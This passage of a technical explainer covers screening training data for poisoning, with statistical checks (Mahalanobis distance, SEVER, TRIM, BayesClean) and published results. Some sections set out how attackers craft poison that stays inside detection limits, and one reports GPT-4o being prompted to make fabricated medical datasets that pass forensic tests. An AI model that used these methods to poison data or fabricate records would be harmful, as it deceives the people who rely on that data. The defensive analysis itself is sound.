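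Wjst analysed the same data in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). He too found the mismatched names, along with an excess of patients aged 17, planned operations at weekends, unevenly distributed second and third digits, and no missing values. But he did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery, so he didn't consider its absence a flaw. Comparing the data with genuine records of similar operations could have settled this disagreement.

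Taloni told Hanson that the team had used one simple prompt, and that further prompts could correct the faults. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They generated 12 datasets with a newer model, GPT-4o, and 103 of 304 tests on them found signs of fabrication. They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and generated 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on these found any signs, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

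If all 304 had been significance tests at the 5% level, genuine data would have produced about 15 flags. The refined datasets were therefore hard to tell from real ones by the number of flags alone. The fabricators had an advantage, though, because they knew which tests to prepare for. Wilkinson is less worried because he thinks most fabricators have little skill and would not know what to ask for. That may be true of researchers under pressure to publish, but it is risky to assume it of someone who sets out to poison a model. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) also warns that fabricated patient records can be plausible enough to raise no automated flags.

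### Innocent explanations

Ordinary data handling can produce every one of these signs:

| What happened | Sign it produces |
|---|---|
| Applicants rounded their balances | Uneven last digits |
| Someone converted rounded amounts from another currency | Missing rounding |
| Two departments merged files that contained the same loans under different numbers | Repeated blocks and near duplicates |
| An analyst filled blanks with the column mean | Too little spread, repeated values and weaker correlations |
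| A data vendor added random noise to protect privacy | Missing rounding and weaker correlations |
| The lender sampled equal numbers from each age group | A flat distribution of ages |
| The online form made every field compulsory | No missing values |

The person who prepared the file can often confirm such an explanation in a few minutes, and the screener can then check it. For example, if someone converted the amounts from euros, dividing by the exchange rate should restore the round numbers.

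These signs are also absent from many kinds of poisoning. An attacker who copies genuine applications also copies their digits, rounding and correlations, so only a search for duplicates is likely to find the copies. An employee who relabels existing loans leaves no duplicates either.

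## Checks on whole records and their labels

If an employee relabels a repaid loan as a default, the record still has an ordinary income, an ordinary age and a valid label. The combination may look odd, because the applicant resembles people who repay. To find such records, a screener has to examine all of a record's values and its label together.

### Combinations that column checks miss

Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9, so high earners nearly always ask for large loans. One applicant's income is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the loan amount is 2 below its own mean. About 1 value in 22 lies at least that far out, so neither value is unusual by itself. But the two z-scores differ by 4, and among clean records this difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. The applicant's difference is therefore about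 8.9 standard deviations from the mean.

The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to any number of columns:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the record, μ is the list of column means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair. For two rescaled columns with z-scores a and b and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

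The applicant's values give (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so d is 8.9. If both values were 2 above the mean, the result would be (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, and d would be 2.1. With two normally distributed columns, about one clean record in 1,000 has a distance above 3.7.

A clean record's usual distance from the centre grows with the number of columns. In the loan table's 100 columns, the squared distance of a clean record averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so most records are about 10 from the centre. One in 1,000 is more than 12.2 away, a squared distance of 149. A single value with a z-score of 5 adds only 25 to the roughly 99 that the other columns contribute. The total of 124 is unremarkable, but a z-score check would flag the value, so a screener needs both kinds of check.

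Masking is a problem here too if the screener computes the means and covariances from the suspect table. The limit on the z-score of a group of equal outliers, √((1 − ε)/ε), also applies to the Mahalanobis distance of a group of identical records. For 100 identical records in 10,000, the limit is 9.9, so those records would appear slightly closer to the centre than a typical clean record, however extreme their values. A search for duplicates would find them, but for groups that vary more, the screener can take the means and covariances from a trusted table or use the minimum covariance determinant. This method looks for the most compact subset containing at least half the records, and calculates the centre and covariances from that subset alone.

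### What each check measures

The Mahalanobis distance is one of several ways to score a whole record:

| Check | A record is suspicious if | Poisoned records it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | It is far from the average record with its label | False labels where the classes overlap |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Few other records resemble it | Groups that resemble one another |
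| Distance from the main directions | It breaks the usual relations between columns | Extreme records that keep those relations |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | Records in crowded regions |
| Disagreement with neighbours' labels | Most similar records have a different label | Groups that share a false label |
| Error under a fitted model | The model predicts its label badly | Records that have pulled the model towards them |

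The screener finds each class centre by averaging the repaid and defaulted loans separately, then measures each record's distance from the centre for its label. A relabelled loan is measured from the wrong centre, but this helps to expose it only if the two centres are far apart. If they differ by one standard deviation in 5 of the 100 columns, using the wrong centre adds about 5 to a squared distance that already has a standard deviation of about 14.

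Neighbour distances also become less informative as columns are added, which is part of the curse of dimensionality. Two clean records in the loan table are typically about 14 apart, and even the nearest neighbour is about 11 away, so ordinary records look rather isolated. The local outlier factor, a variation on the neighbour-distance check, compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. This avoids flagging everyone in a sparse but genuine group, such as the very rich.

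A common neighbour-based score for a record is its distance to the fifth-nearest record. If six poisoned records are nearly alike, each has five close neighbours, so none stands out. Measuring distances to records in a trusted table instead keeps the poisoned records from lowering one another's scores.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the records vary most, and a record's score is its distance from them. For income and loan amount, the main direction is the line on which the two z-scores are equal. The applicant with z-scores of +2 and −2 is 2.8 away from this line, while clean records are typically about 0.3 away. The check doesn't help when a table's columns are independent, because no direction is then more important than another.

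An autoencoder is a neural network that can do something similar when the relations between columns are curved. It compresses each record into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it, and a large reconstruction error is suspicious. This error depends only on the features, so it can't reveal a false label. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore add a classifier and combine its error with the reconstruction error. They report better detection than existing methods even when up to 30% of the detector's own training data was poisoned, but they tested it only on images. They sort the scores into two groups, clean and poisoned, instead of choosing a cut-off, so a screener would need another way to tell when a table has no poisoned records.

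An isolation forest splits the table at random values of randomly chosen columns until each record is alone. Unusual records need fewer splits, so each record is scored by its average number of splits over many random trees, which keeps the score stable. The score gives little evidence of a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary value, such as a loan amount of 7,310 dollars.

The neighbour-label check assumes that similar records usually have the same label. Suppose 10% of the lender's borrowers default and the features predict default only weakly. Most of the ten nearest neighbours of almost any record will then be repaid loans. The check would flag nearly all of the 1,000 or so genuine defaults, along with any repaid loans that someone relabelled as defaults. It would hardly ever flag a default relabelled "repaid", the change a fraudster would be more likely to want.

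### A hundred records that shift every column

Suppose the loan table's 100 columns are independent and each of the 100 poisoned records has the value +1 in every column. No value is unusual, and each record's distance from the centre is √100 = 10, the same as for a typical clean record. Checking one record at a time, whether in one column or all of them, therefore reveals nothing wrong. Comparing the records with each other would show that they are identical.

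The group raises each column mean by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is one standard error. With the Bonferroni cut-off of 3.48, each column has about a 0.7% chance of triggering an alarm, so the chance of at least one alarm across the 100 columns is about 48%, compared with 5% for a clean table.

Testing all the means together works much better. The joint statistic is the number of records times the squared Mahalanobis distance between the table's column means and the clean ones:

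T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − μ).

With independent columns, this is the sum of the squared shifts, each measured in standard errors. In a clean table, chance alone gives a total of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The poisoning adds 1 for each column, which raises the total to about 200, or 7 standard deviations above the clean average. If the screener has only a clean sample of 10,000 records for comparison, the expected total is about 150, or 3.5 standard deviations above that average.

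The covariance matrix reveals the group even without a reference mean. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the records vary most. In a clean table with independent columns, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but chance raises the largest eigenvalue to about

(1 + √(100/10,000))² = 1.21.

The poisoned records all lie 10 away from the centre along the direction in which every column rises together. They increase the variance in that direction to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1.98, and chance variation brings the largest eigenvalue to about 2.0.

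| Measurement | Clean table | Table with 100 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm from the column tests | 5% | 48% |
| Joint statistic, clean means known | 100 ± 14 | About 200 |
| Largest covariance eigenvalue | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The eigenvalue check also helps identify suspect records. Along the direction it finds, the poisoned records are about 10 from the centre, while nearly all clean ones are within 4. The screener can sort the table by this distance and read the farthest records first. This works even if the poisoned records aren't identical, as long as they shift the means in the same direction.

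The same check is weak when the attacker changes only one column. One hundred values of 3 in a single column raise its variance by 0.08, but in a table of this size, chance variation in the largest eigenvalue masks any increase below about 0.1. The tail count for that column detects the change far better.

Real columns are correlated, which makes the eigenvalue harder to interpret. If every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.3, the variance along the direction in which they all rise together would already be 30.7, and the poisoned records would add only about 0.7. In the same case, each poisoned record has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.8 from the centre, while almost all clean records have a distance of at least 7. A screener who flags only large distances would miss all 100 poisoned records. Flagging very small distances as well would catch them.

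### From robust statistics to SEVER

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied estimates that withstand outliers, but for a long time the methods that worked well on many columns were too slow to use. Taking the median of each column works very well for one column but not for many. In the example with +1 in every column, each median moves by about 0.013, slightly more than the mean does.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that outliers in many dimensions can move the mean significantly even when no one can identify them individually. With d columns, the combined error of the column medians can be as large as a constant times ε√d, which grows as the table gets wider. Tukey's median avoids this by considering every direction through the data, but there are infinitely many directions and computing it is generally impractical.

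Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) gave a practical solution in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. They observed that a few poisoned records can move the mean a lot only if many of them lie very far out in some direction. To move the mean by s, a share ε of the records must lie on average about s/ε away in that direction, which adds roughly s²/ε to the variance. In the loan example, s is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so the poisoned records lie about 10 away on average and add roughly 1 to the variance.

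The filter finds the direction with the most excess variance, removes records that are too far out along it, and repeats this until no direction has excess variance. Either the filter removes mostly poisoned records, or the mean is already close to the true mean. The remaining error in the mean depends on the share of poisoned records but doesn't grow with the number of columns. This guarantee requires assumptions about the clean data, such as a normal distribution, that a real loan table meets only roughly.

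Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the same idea to a trained model. A record's contribution to the adjustment of the model's weights, such as (p − y)x in logistic regression, is called its gradient, and it depends on the label as well as the features. SEVER works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
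3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each record by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
4. Remove the records with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with simpler checks, including distance from the mean, error under the model, and the overall size of the gradient. They used attacks chosen to be hard on these checks:

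| Data | Poisoned records | Error with SEVER | Error with simpler checks | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 1% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% | 3% |
| Activity of drug compounds (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.23 |

In the regression experiments, most of the simpler checks did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly good records and so gave the poisoned ones more influence. Histograms showed that the poisoned records' distance and error scores were well inside the normal range, which is why these checks tended to miss them, while their SEVER scores were far outside it.

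SEVER sometimes needs more than one round of removal. If the model already classifies a poisoned record correctly by a wide margin, the record's gradient can be zero, so SEVER can't find it until it has removed other poisoned records. With 3% poison in the Enron data, 6 of 48 attacks still raised the error substantially after two rounds, to as much as 13.5%. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six.

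The comparison favours all the checks because the number of records they removed depended on the true poisoning fraction. SEVER also assumes that clean gradients don't vary much more in one direction than in others. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. A lender could allow for this by first running SEVER on a trusted table and recording which scores are normal.

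The older methods also have limits. The minimum covariance determinant requires more than twice as many records as columns. The loan table has enough records, but the Enron data has only 4,137 training emails for 5,116 features.

### Attacks that made no effort to hide

Several early tests of whole-record checks gave excellent results, partly because the attackers did not take the checks into account. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that maximise a classifier's error. The only constraint was that each feature value be valid, so the poisoned records tended to lie far from genuine ones with the same label.

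The defence starts with a small trusted dataset, divided by class. One check removes a new record if its distance to the nearest of 20 trusted records drawn from its class exceeds the 99th percentile for trusted data. For the spam test, the researchers trained the classifier on 200 emails with 54 yes-or-no features and used another 200 as trusted data. At the highest poisoning level, they added 40 poisoned records, equal to 20% of the original 200. They also used images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7.

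| Test | Error without poison | Error with 20% poison | Error after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, attack that maximises error | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits, attack that maximises error | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, random relabelling | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The check undid nearly all the damage from the strongest attack on the spam filter, but less than half the damage from random relabelling. Relabelled emails are real emails, and on average they lie closer to the class they were moved into than the attack's artificial records do. A lender may likewise find that the poisoned records that do the most harm to an unprotected model are the easiest to remove.

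The local outlier factor gave the lowest error of any method on the spam data, 11.1%, but the highest on the digits, between 7.9% and 15.5% depending on the cut-off. Paudice and colleagues suggest that the digit result was poor because it is hard to estimate how crowded a region is with 784 features. All of their checks require trusted data.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their datasets covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. With 20% poison, one regression model's predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth.

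The study describes the poisoned records as "inliers" because their distribution resembles that of the training data. But in its faster attack, every poisoned label is exactly at the top or bottom of the permitted range, and most of its strongest attacks start from such labels. A range rule accepts these values. A frequency table of the labels would reveal the faster attack, since a fifth of the records would have one of just two values. The study did not test column checks of this kind, so it shows less about poison that looks normal than the word "inliers" suggests.

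Their defence, TRIM, uses each record's error under a fitted model. A simpler version would train on the whole table and remove the records with the largest errors, but poisoned records can pull the model towards themselves. Suppose four genuine records have one feature x and a numeric label y equal to x, and one poisoned record has x = 10 and y = 0. Fitting y = bx to all five by least squares gives b = 30/130, or about 0.23, instead of 1.

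| Record (x, y) | Error with all five records | Error after removing (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| (3, 3) | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| (4, 4) | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| (10, 0), poisoned | 2.31 | 1.23 |

A genuine record has the largest error. Removing it makes the model worse, and the poisoned record then fits better than three of the four genuine ones.

TRIM instead starts with a random subset the size of the clean data, here four records. It fits the model to this subset, calculates the error of all five records, keeps the four with the smallest errors, and repeats until their total error stops changing. If the first subset leaves out the poisoned record, b is 1 and TRIM removes that record immediately. If it starts from any of the other four subsets, it ends up removing (4, 4). Running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the result with the smallest total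 error solves the problem here, because the right answer has an error of zero.

TRIM did much better on real data than in this small example. In all the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, its mean squared error was at most about 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. Older robust methods were unreliable. On house prices, the attack raised one regression model's error to 60 times its clean level. RANSAC, which repeatedly fits models to random samples and counts the outliers, reduced the error to 4.7 times the clean level. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, made the error 3.3 times worse than with no defence.

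Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If there are α poisoned records for every clean one, the best possible subset gives a model whose mean squared error on at least a share 1 − α of the clean records is no more than

1 / (1 − α)

times the clean model's error, for regression without a penalty on large weights. With α = 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times. TRIM may settle on a worse subset, as it does in the small example, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

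TRIM also needs the number of poisoned records as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) criticises the evaluation for supplying this number, which a defender generally doesn't know. If a lender with 100 poisoned records set TRIM to remove 20, it would leave at least 80 in place. If the lender set it to remove 500, it would discard at least 400 genuine records, mostly those of borrowers whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. The lender can try several values and see how much the model changes, but this doesn't reveal which value is right.

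### Records that are too typical

Most of these checks look for records that are too far from the others. Beta Poisoning, an attack from 2021, produces records close to the average of one class and gives them the label of the other, so the opposite test works better. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the poisoned records also lie very close together, and designed four checks around these two signs:

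- **Neighbour distance** flags a record if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small.
- **Mean distance** flags a record if it is too close to the average of the other class.
- **Clustering** sorts the records of one class into groups by their distance from the other class's average and flags the closest group.
- **Neighbourhood comparison** flags a record if the most common label among the nearest tenth of the dataset differs from that among the nearest fifth.

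When 20% of the records were poisoned, the neighbour-distance and mean-distance checks found every poisoned record without a false alarm on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clustering was perfect on one collection and nearly perfect on the other. Neighbourhood comparison found at least 98% of the poisoned images, but 38% to 45% of the images it flagged were clean, probably because images near the boundary between two classes naturally have neighbours from both.

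These scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which records are poisoned. The neighbour-distance check was perfect with a cut-off between 3 and 5 but much worse below 3, and the best value depends on the data. They tested only images, with two classes in each test. Tables can contain dense groups for innocent reasons, such as a standard loan that many similar applicants take out.

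The 20% poisoning fraction also helps the neighbour-distance check work. The tenth of the dataset nearest to a poisoned image can consist entirely of other poisoned images, so the average distance is very small. In the loan table, the nearest tenth would be 1,000 records, of which at most 99 could be other poisoned ones. The average would be close to normal even if all 100 poisoned records were nearly identical. To find a group that small, a lender should measure the distance to perhaps the nearest 20 or 50 records instead, and take the cut-off from a trusted table.

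## Poison that stays inside the limits of the checks

An attacker who knows roughly where a lender sets its limits can write records that are neither too far from the others nor too close to them. These records can pass every check and still do harm, because the checks measure how unusual each record is, while the damage depends on how many records pull the model in the same direction. In clean data, the errors largely cancel because about as many borrowers do better than the model predicts as do worse. Errors of the same size in poisoned records don't cancel if they all lie on the side that suits the attacker.

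### A line tilted by ordinary records

A model with a single feature is enough to show this. Suppose x is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the label is y = 0.8x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. Now suppose 20% of the records are poisoned. Half of these have x = 4 and a label 1.8 below the true line, and the other half have x = −4 and a label 1.8 above it. By the usual measures, they look ordinary:

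| Measure | Poisoned record | Clean records that are more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score of x | 1.4 | 20% |
| Z-score of y | 0.5 | About 65% |
| Distance from the true line | 1.5 standard deviations | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.0 | About 9% |

A least-squares line through the clean records has a slope of 0.80. With the poisoned records included, the slope is 0.65, and the prediction for x = 5 falls from 4.0 to 3.3. In general, if a share ε of the records lies at a distance a from the centre of x and a distance r from the true line, always on the side that flattens it, the slope falls by

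εar / (average of x² over the whole table).

Here that is 0.2 × 4 × 1.8 / 9.87, or about 0.15.

Removing the records with the largest errors makes the result worse. Each poisoned record lies about 1.2 from the tilted line, and about a third of the clean records lie farther away. A screener who discards the 20% of records with the largest errors therefore discards only clean ones. Refitting the line and repeating the removal, as TRIM does, lowers the slope to about 0.53.

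A comparison with trusted data would easily expose this attack. In a table of 1,000 records, a slope of 0.65 is about 11 standard errors below 0.80. But if only 1% of 10,000 records were poisoned in the same way, the slope would fall by 0.009, or about two standard errors. A small change in the lender's customers could also cause a drop of that size.

An attack can also change how two features are related without changing the distribution of either one. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) ranks attacks by the statistics they disturb. Attacks at the lowest level change the number of records, those at the next level change the distribution of one feature, and those at the highest level change only the relation between two features. The paper is about models that generate data, but its ranking also applies to the loan table.

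Suppose two of the lender's columns are independent, and the 100 poisoned records contain ordinary values of both, paired so that their correlation within the group is −1. Across the whole table, the correlation moves from 0 to −0.01. That is one standard error, well below the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.4 for the 4,950 pairs that 100 columns form. If all 100 records came from one broker with 500 applications, the correlation in that broker's data would be −0.2, or 4.5 standard errors. But testing every pair for each of 20 brokers raises the cut-off to 5.0, so the lender would probably still miss the group. If the lender tested only ten important pairs per broker, chosen in advance, such as income and loan amount, the cut-off would be 3.7, and the test would catch the group roughly three times in four.

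### Five checks and 3% poison

In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang measured how much damage an attacker can do while passing common checks. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the defender scores every record, discards the most unusual 5% of each class and trains on the rest. The researchers tried five scores, one at a time:

- distance to the class centre
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
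- error under a model fitted to all the records
- distance from the main directions of the data
- distance to the fifth-nearest record

The attacker could add at most three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, which in the spam data meant 124 emails.

None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these checks, since most of their designers had not considered a defence at all. Even when the researchers adapted one common method to respect the limits on distance, it could not push the spam filter's error above 10%. They then developed three attacks meant to pass all five checks. The last column of this table gives the highest error they reported with 3% poison, against whichever check worked best:

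| Data | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Emails, spam or not (Enron) | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The neighbour check misses clusters of similar poisoned records, however far they lie from the genuine data, because each record has others close to it. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this, since the copies can differ slightly. Clusters also weaken the checks based on a model's error or on the main directions of the data. A model reduces its total error more by fitting a hundred similar records than by fitting one isolated record, so the errors on the clustered records shrink. A large enough cluster can also determine one of the main directions, which makes its records harder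 to detect.

The class centre is much harder to influence. If 3% of a class lies at the edge of the permitted region, all on the same side, the centre moves by only 3% of the distance to that edge. The limit therefore barely moves, and the attacker has to keep poisoned records within it, which reduces the effect each one can have.

This stability depends on the attacker having few records. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, allowed 30% poison. When the defender knew the true class centres, none of the attacks considered pushed the error on the digits above 4%. When the defender calculated the centres from the poisoned data, the error reached 40%. But on the film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the defender knew the true centres. The researchers attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features,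 which give an attacker more room inside the limit.

All of these experiments used linear models on text or images. A loan table with 100 columns gives an attacker far less room to hide poison than 89,527 word counts do, but people who repay and people who default resemble each other much more than the digits 1 and 7 do. The lender's table could therefore fall almost anywhere between the text and digit datasets in how easy it is to poison. No one read the poisoned records in these experiments. Koh and colleagues note that a poisoned set of word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person might have noticed poison that the automatic checks missed.

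The attacker in these experiments was also unusually well informed, with access to the clean training data, the training method and the test set. When the attacker was wrong about the model, because the defender used a different measure of error in training or stopped after a single pass through the data, the attacks still got past four of the checks, but the check based on a model's error reduced the damage considerably. A lender could use this by calculating errors under a second kind of model that it doesn't disclose, although nobody has shown that this works on tables.

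A stronger penalty on large weights did not protect the model, although it seems a natural way to limit the influence of any one record. With the class-centre check in place, test error generally rose as the penalty increased. The penalised model was less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean records, so its predictions for clean records got worse.

Later research on images found similar limits. An outlier filter in *Witches' Brew* (2020) removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, while removing 500 at random would have caught 200. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found that dropping the images with the largest errors removed many clean ones and failed to stop the attack.

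### Damage against detectability

TRIM and SEVER were not among the five checks, and Koh and colleagues wrote that SEVER in particular deserved to be attacked. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested both, along with Huber regression, on four tables with numeric labels:

| Table | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on Lending Club loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
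| House prices in Boston | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of household appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

They attacked linear regression on all four tables and small neural networks on the first two. They replaced 0% to 45% of the clean records with poisoned ones and averaged each result over ten random splits of the data.

The attacker in this study wants to do damage without being detected, but the records that do the most damage are far from the normal pattern and easy to find, while those close to it are hard to find but each do little. The researchers express the balance between damage and stealth as a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. At 0.3, the attacker is stealthy but still seeks some effect, and at 0.1, the attacker mainly tries to avoid detection. The researchers judge how detectable a record is by comparing its label with the prediction of a model trained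 on clean data, allowing for normal scatter. This measure suits defences such as TRIM and SEVER, which look for large errors or unusual gradients.

To judge a defence, they compare the model's error with and without it:

gain = (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence.

If the error is 0.50 without a defence and 0.60 with one, the gain is −20%, and the lender would have done better without using the defence.

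Without any defence, the error was largest at α = 1 and shrank as the attacks became stealthier, as the trade-off predicts. With defences, the picture was less favourable to the defender:

- **At α = 1**, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and did harm above that.
- **At α = 0.1**, most defences had a negative gain.
- **Huber regression** did poorly at every setting on three of the four tables. The exception was appliance energy use.
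- **Neural networks** suffered larger errors than linear regression, and on the loan data the defences generally helped them less.

As with the tilted line, the explanation is that a defence that removes records with large errors can end up removing mostly clean ones. In a simple simulated example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers gave it the exact number.

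Part of the harm may come from how the researchers set up the defences. Because they tested up to 45% poison, they chose strong versions that reject 40% of the records at every poisoning level. With 5% poison, such a defence removes clean records amounting to at least 35% of the table. On the Boston data, that leaves about 150 records for training. A lender who suspected 1% poison would remove far fewer records, so the negative gains at low poison shares are weak evidence of how the defences would perform for that lender. At 40% poison, the rejection rate is about right, so over-removal is a much weaker explanation for any harm.

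The study also omits the comparisons with trusted data that a careful screener would run first. When a quarter of the records are poisoned, comparing the table with last year's may well reveal a change in the labels or their relation to the features. The attacker in the study knew the data and the model but not the defence, so one who also knew the defence could presumably do better.

### BayesClean

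Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted label μ and a standard deviation σ for that prediction. The square of σ has two parts:

σ² = noise in the labels + uncertainty about the model's weights at that record.

BayesClean bases its limits on the estimated noise, σ. It accepts labels within 0.5σ of the prediction, marks those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects those further away. Poisoned records that don't follow the clean pattern tend to increase σ, so the limits widen as the amount of poison grows. The method needs neither a trusted dataset nor an estimate of the poisoned share, and the researchers used the same multiples of σ for all four tables.

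In the experiments, they removed the records marked for inspection as well as the rejected ones, which could discard most of the clean data. If errors are normally distributed, about 62% of clean records lie more than 0.5σ from the prediction, or about 6,100 of the 9,900 clean records in the loan table. Removing only those beyond 1.5σ would still discard about 1,300 clean records.

The published formula accepts a record if |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|, which does not match the interval described in the text when labels can be negative. For example, if the prediction μ is −2 and σ is 1, the formula rejects a label of −2, even though it equals the prediction. Comparing |y − μ| with 0.5σ avoids this, but the reported results may not carry over exactly.

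BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. With fewer poisoned records and more aggressive attacks, it did about as well as the others. Its gain was steadier as the poisoned share rose, whereas TRIM and SEVER usually started well and then got worse. On neural networks, it was competitive in most cases, but several defences had negative gains.

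Even a better rule recovers only part of the loss, and the tilted line may be the reason. With 20% poison, removing every record more than 0.5σ from the tilted line would eliminate all the poisoned records and about 62% of the clean ones. The slope would rise only from 0.65 to about 0.67, because the remaining clean records are the ones closest to the tilted line. TRIM's slope of 0.53 is worse, but neither is near the true 0.80.

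DUTI, another defence in the comparison, finds the training records that most affect the model's errors on a small set of trusted records. It performed well on three tables and poorly on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records, compared with 101 on the loan data. For a lender that can verify a hundred applications against payslips, DUTI may be more useful than BayesClean, whose advantage appears when a larger share of the data is poisoned than most brokers could manage. An owner of thousands of identical sensors has more reason to consider BayesClean.

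### What each limit buys

Staying inside the limits is expensive for the attacker, and the tilted line shows how expensive. Suppose the screener knows the true line from trusted data and removes every record beyond a certain distance from it. The attacker still places records at x = 4 and x = −4, exactly at the limit, and wants to lower the slope to 0.65:

| Limit, in standard deviations of the noise | Clean records removed | Poisoned share needed |
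|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fewer than one in a million | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 45% | 49% |

Tightening the distance limit from 5 to 3 removes almost no clean records and nearly doubles the amount of poison needed. Tightening it from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the amount of poison needed even more, but it also removes almost half of the honest borrowers from the lender's data. Tightening is therefore most worthwhile while the limit is still fairly loose.

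The checks also work best alongside a cap on how many records one source can supply. If a broker supplies 2% of the table and poisons every record, the slope falls to 0.74 with a limit of 5 standard deviations and to 0.78 with a limit of 1.5. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, an attacker can make up for weaker records by adding more of them, but the attacker then needs access to more of the table.

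Koh and colleagues estimated what individual checks contributed in their experiments:

| Check | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | Essential, since without it the attacker could change the model arbitrarily |
| Distance along the line between class centres | Lowered the error by a few percentage points |
| Error under a fitted model | A few points on the spam data, and more if the attacker misjudged the model |
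| Distance to neighbours or from the main directions | Nothing against these attacks |

On the digits, the check along the line between the centres kept the error close to its clean level. Without it, 1% poison raised the error to 4%. The neighbour check did not help here because the attackers had prepared for it, but it can still catch someone who adds a few isolated, bizarre records.

A limit on numbers alone would be enough if a model could minimise its count of wrong predictions directly. An attacker with a share ε of the records could then raise the error on the clean training records by at most about

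ε / (1 − ε),

or 3.1 percentage points at 3%. The spam filter's error rose by about 21 points. Like most classifiers, it minimised a smoother measure that grows as a prediction gets further from the label, so one very wrong record can count for many slightly wrong ones. Range rules and distance limits reduce this leverage without removing it.

A defender can estimate how much a limit protects a particular table. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives a method for calculating an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack within fixed limits could do to a linear classifier. With 30% poison, the bound on the error was 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs of dogs and fish. The calculation assumes that the table is large enough for errors on training records to resemble errors on new ones, and that removing outliers hardly changes what the model learns from clean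 data. The bound covers only overall loss of accuracy, so a low bound doesn't rule out an attack on a single applicant.

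## Attacks that need only a few records

An attack on a single applicant may need only one poisoned record, which barely registers in statistics computed over a whole column. Suppose a table has 2,400 records, and someone replaces an average value in one rescaled column with a value of 3. The mean moves by 3/2,400 = 0.00125, while chance alone typically moves it by 1/√2,400, or about 0.02. Other statistics do little better:

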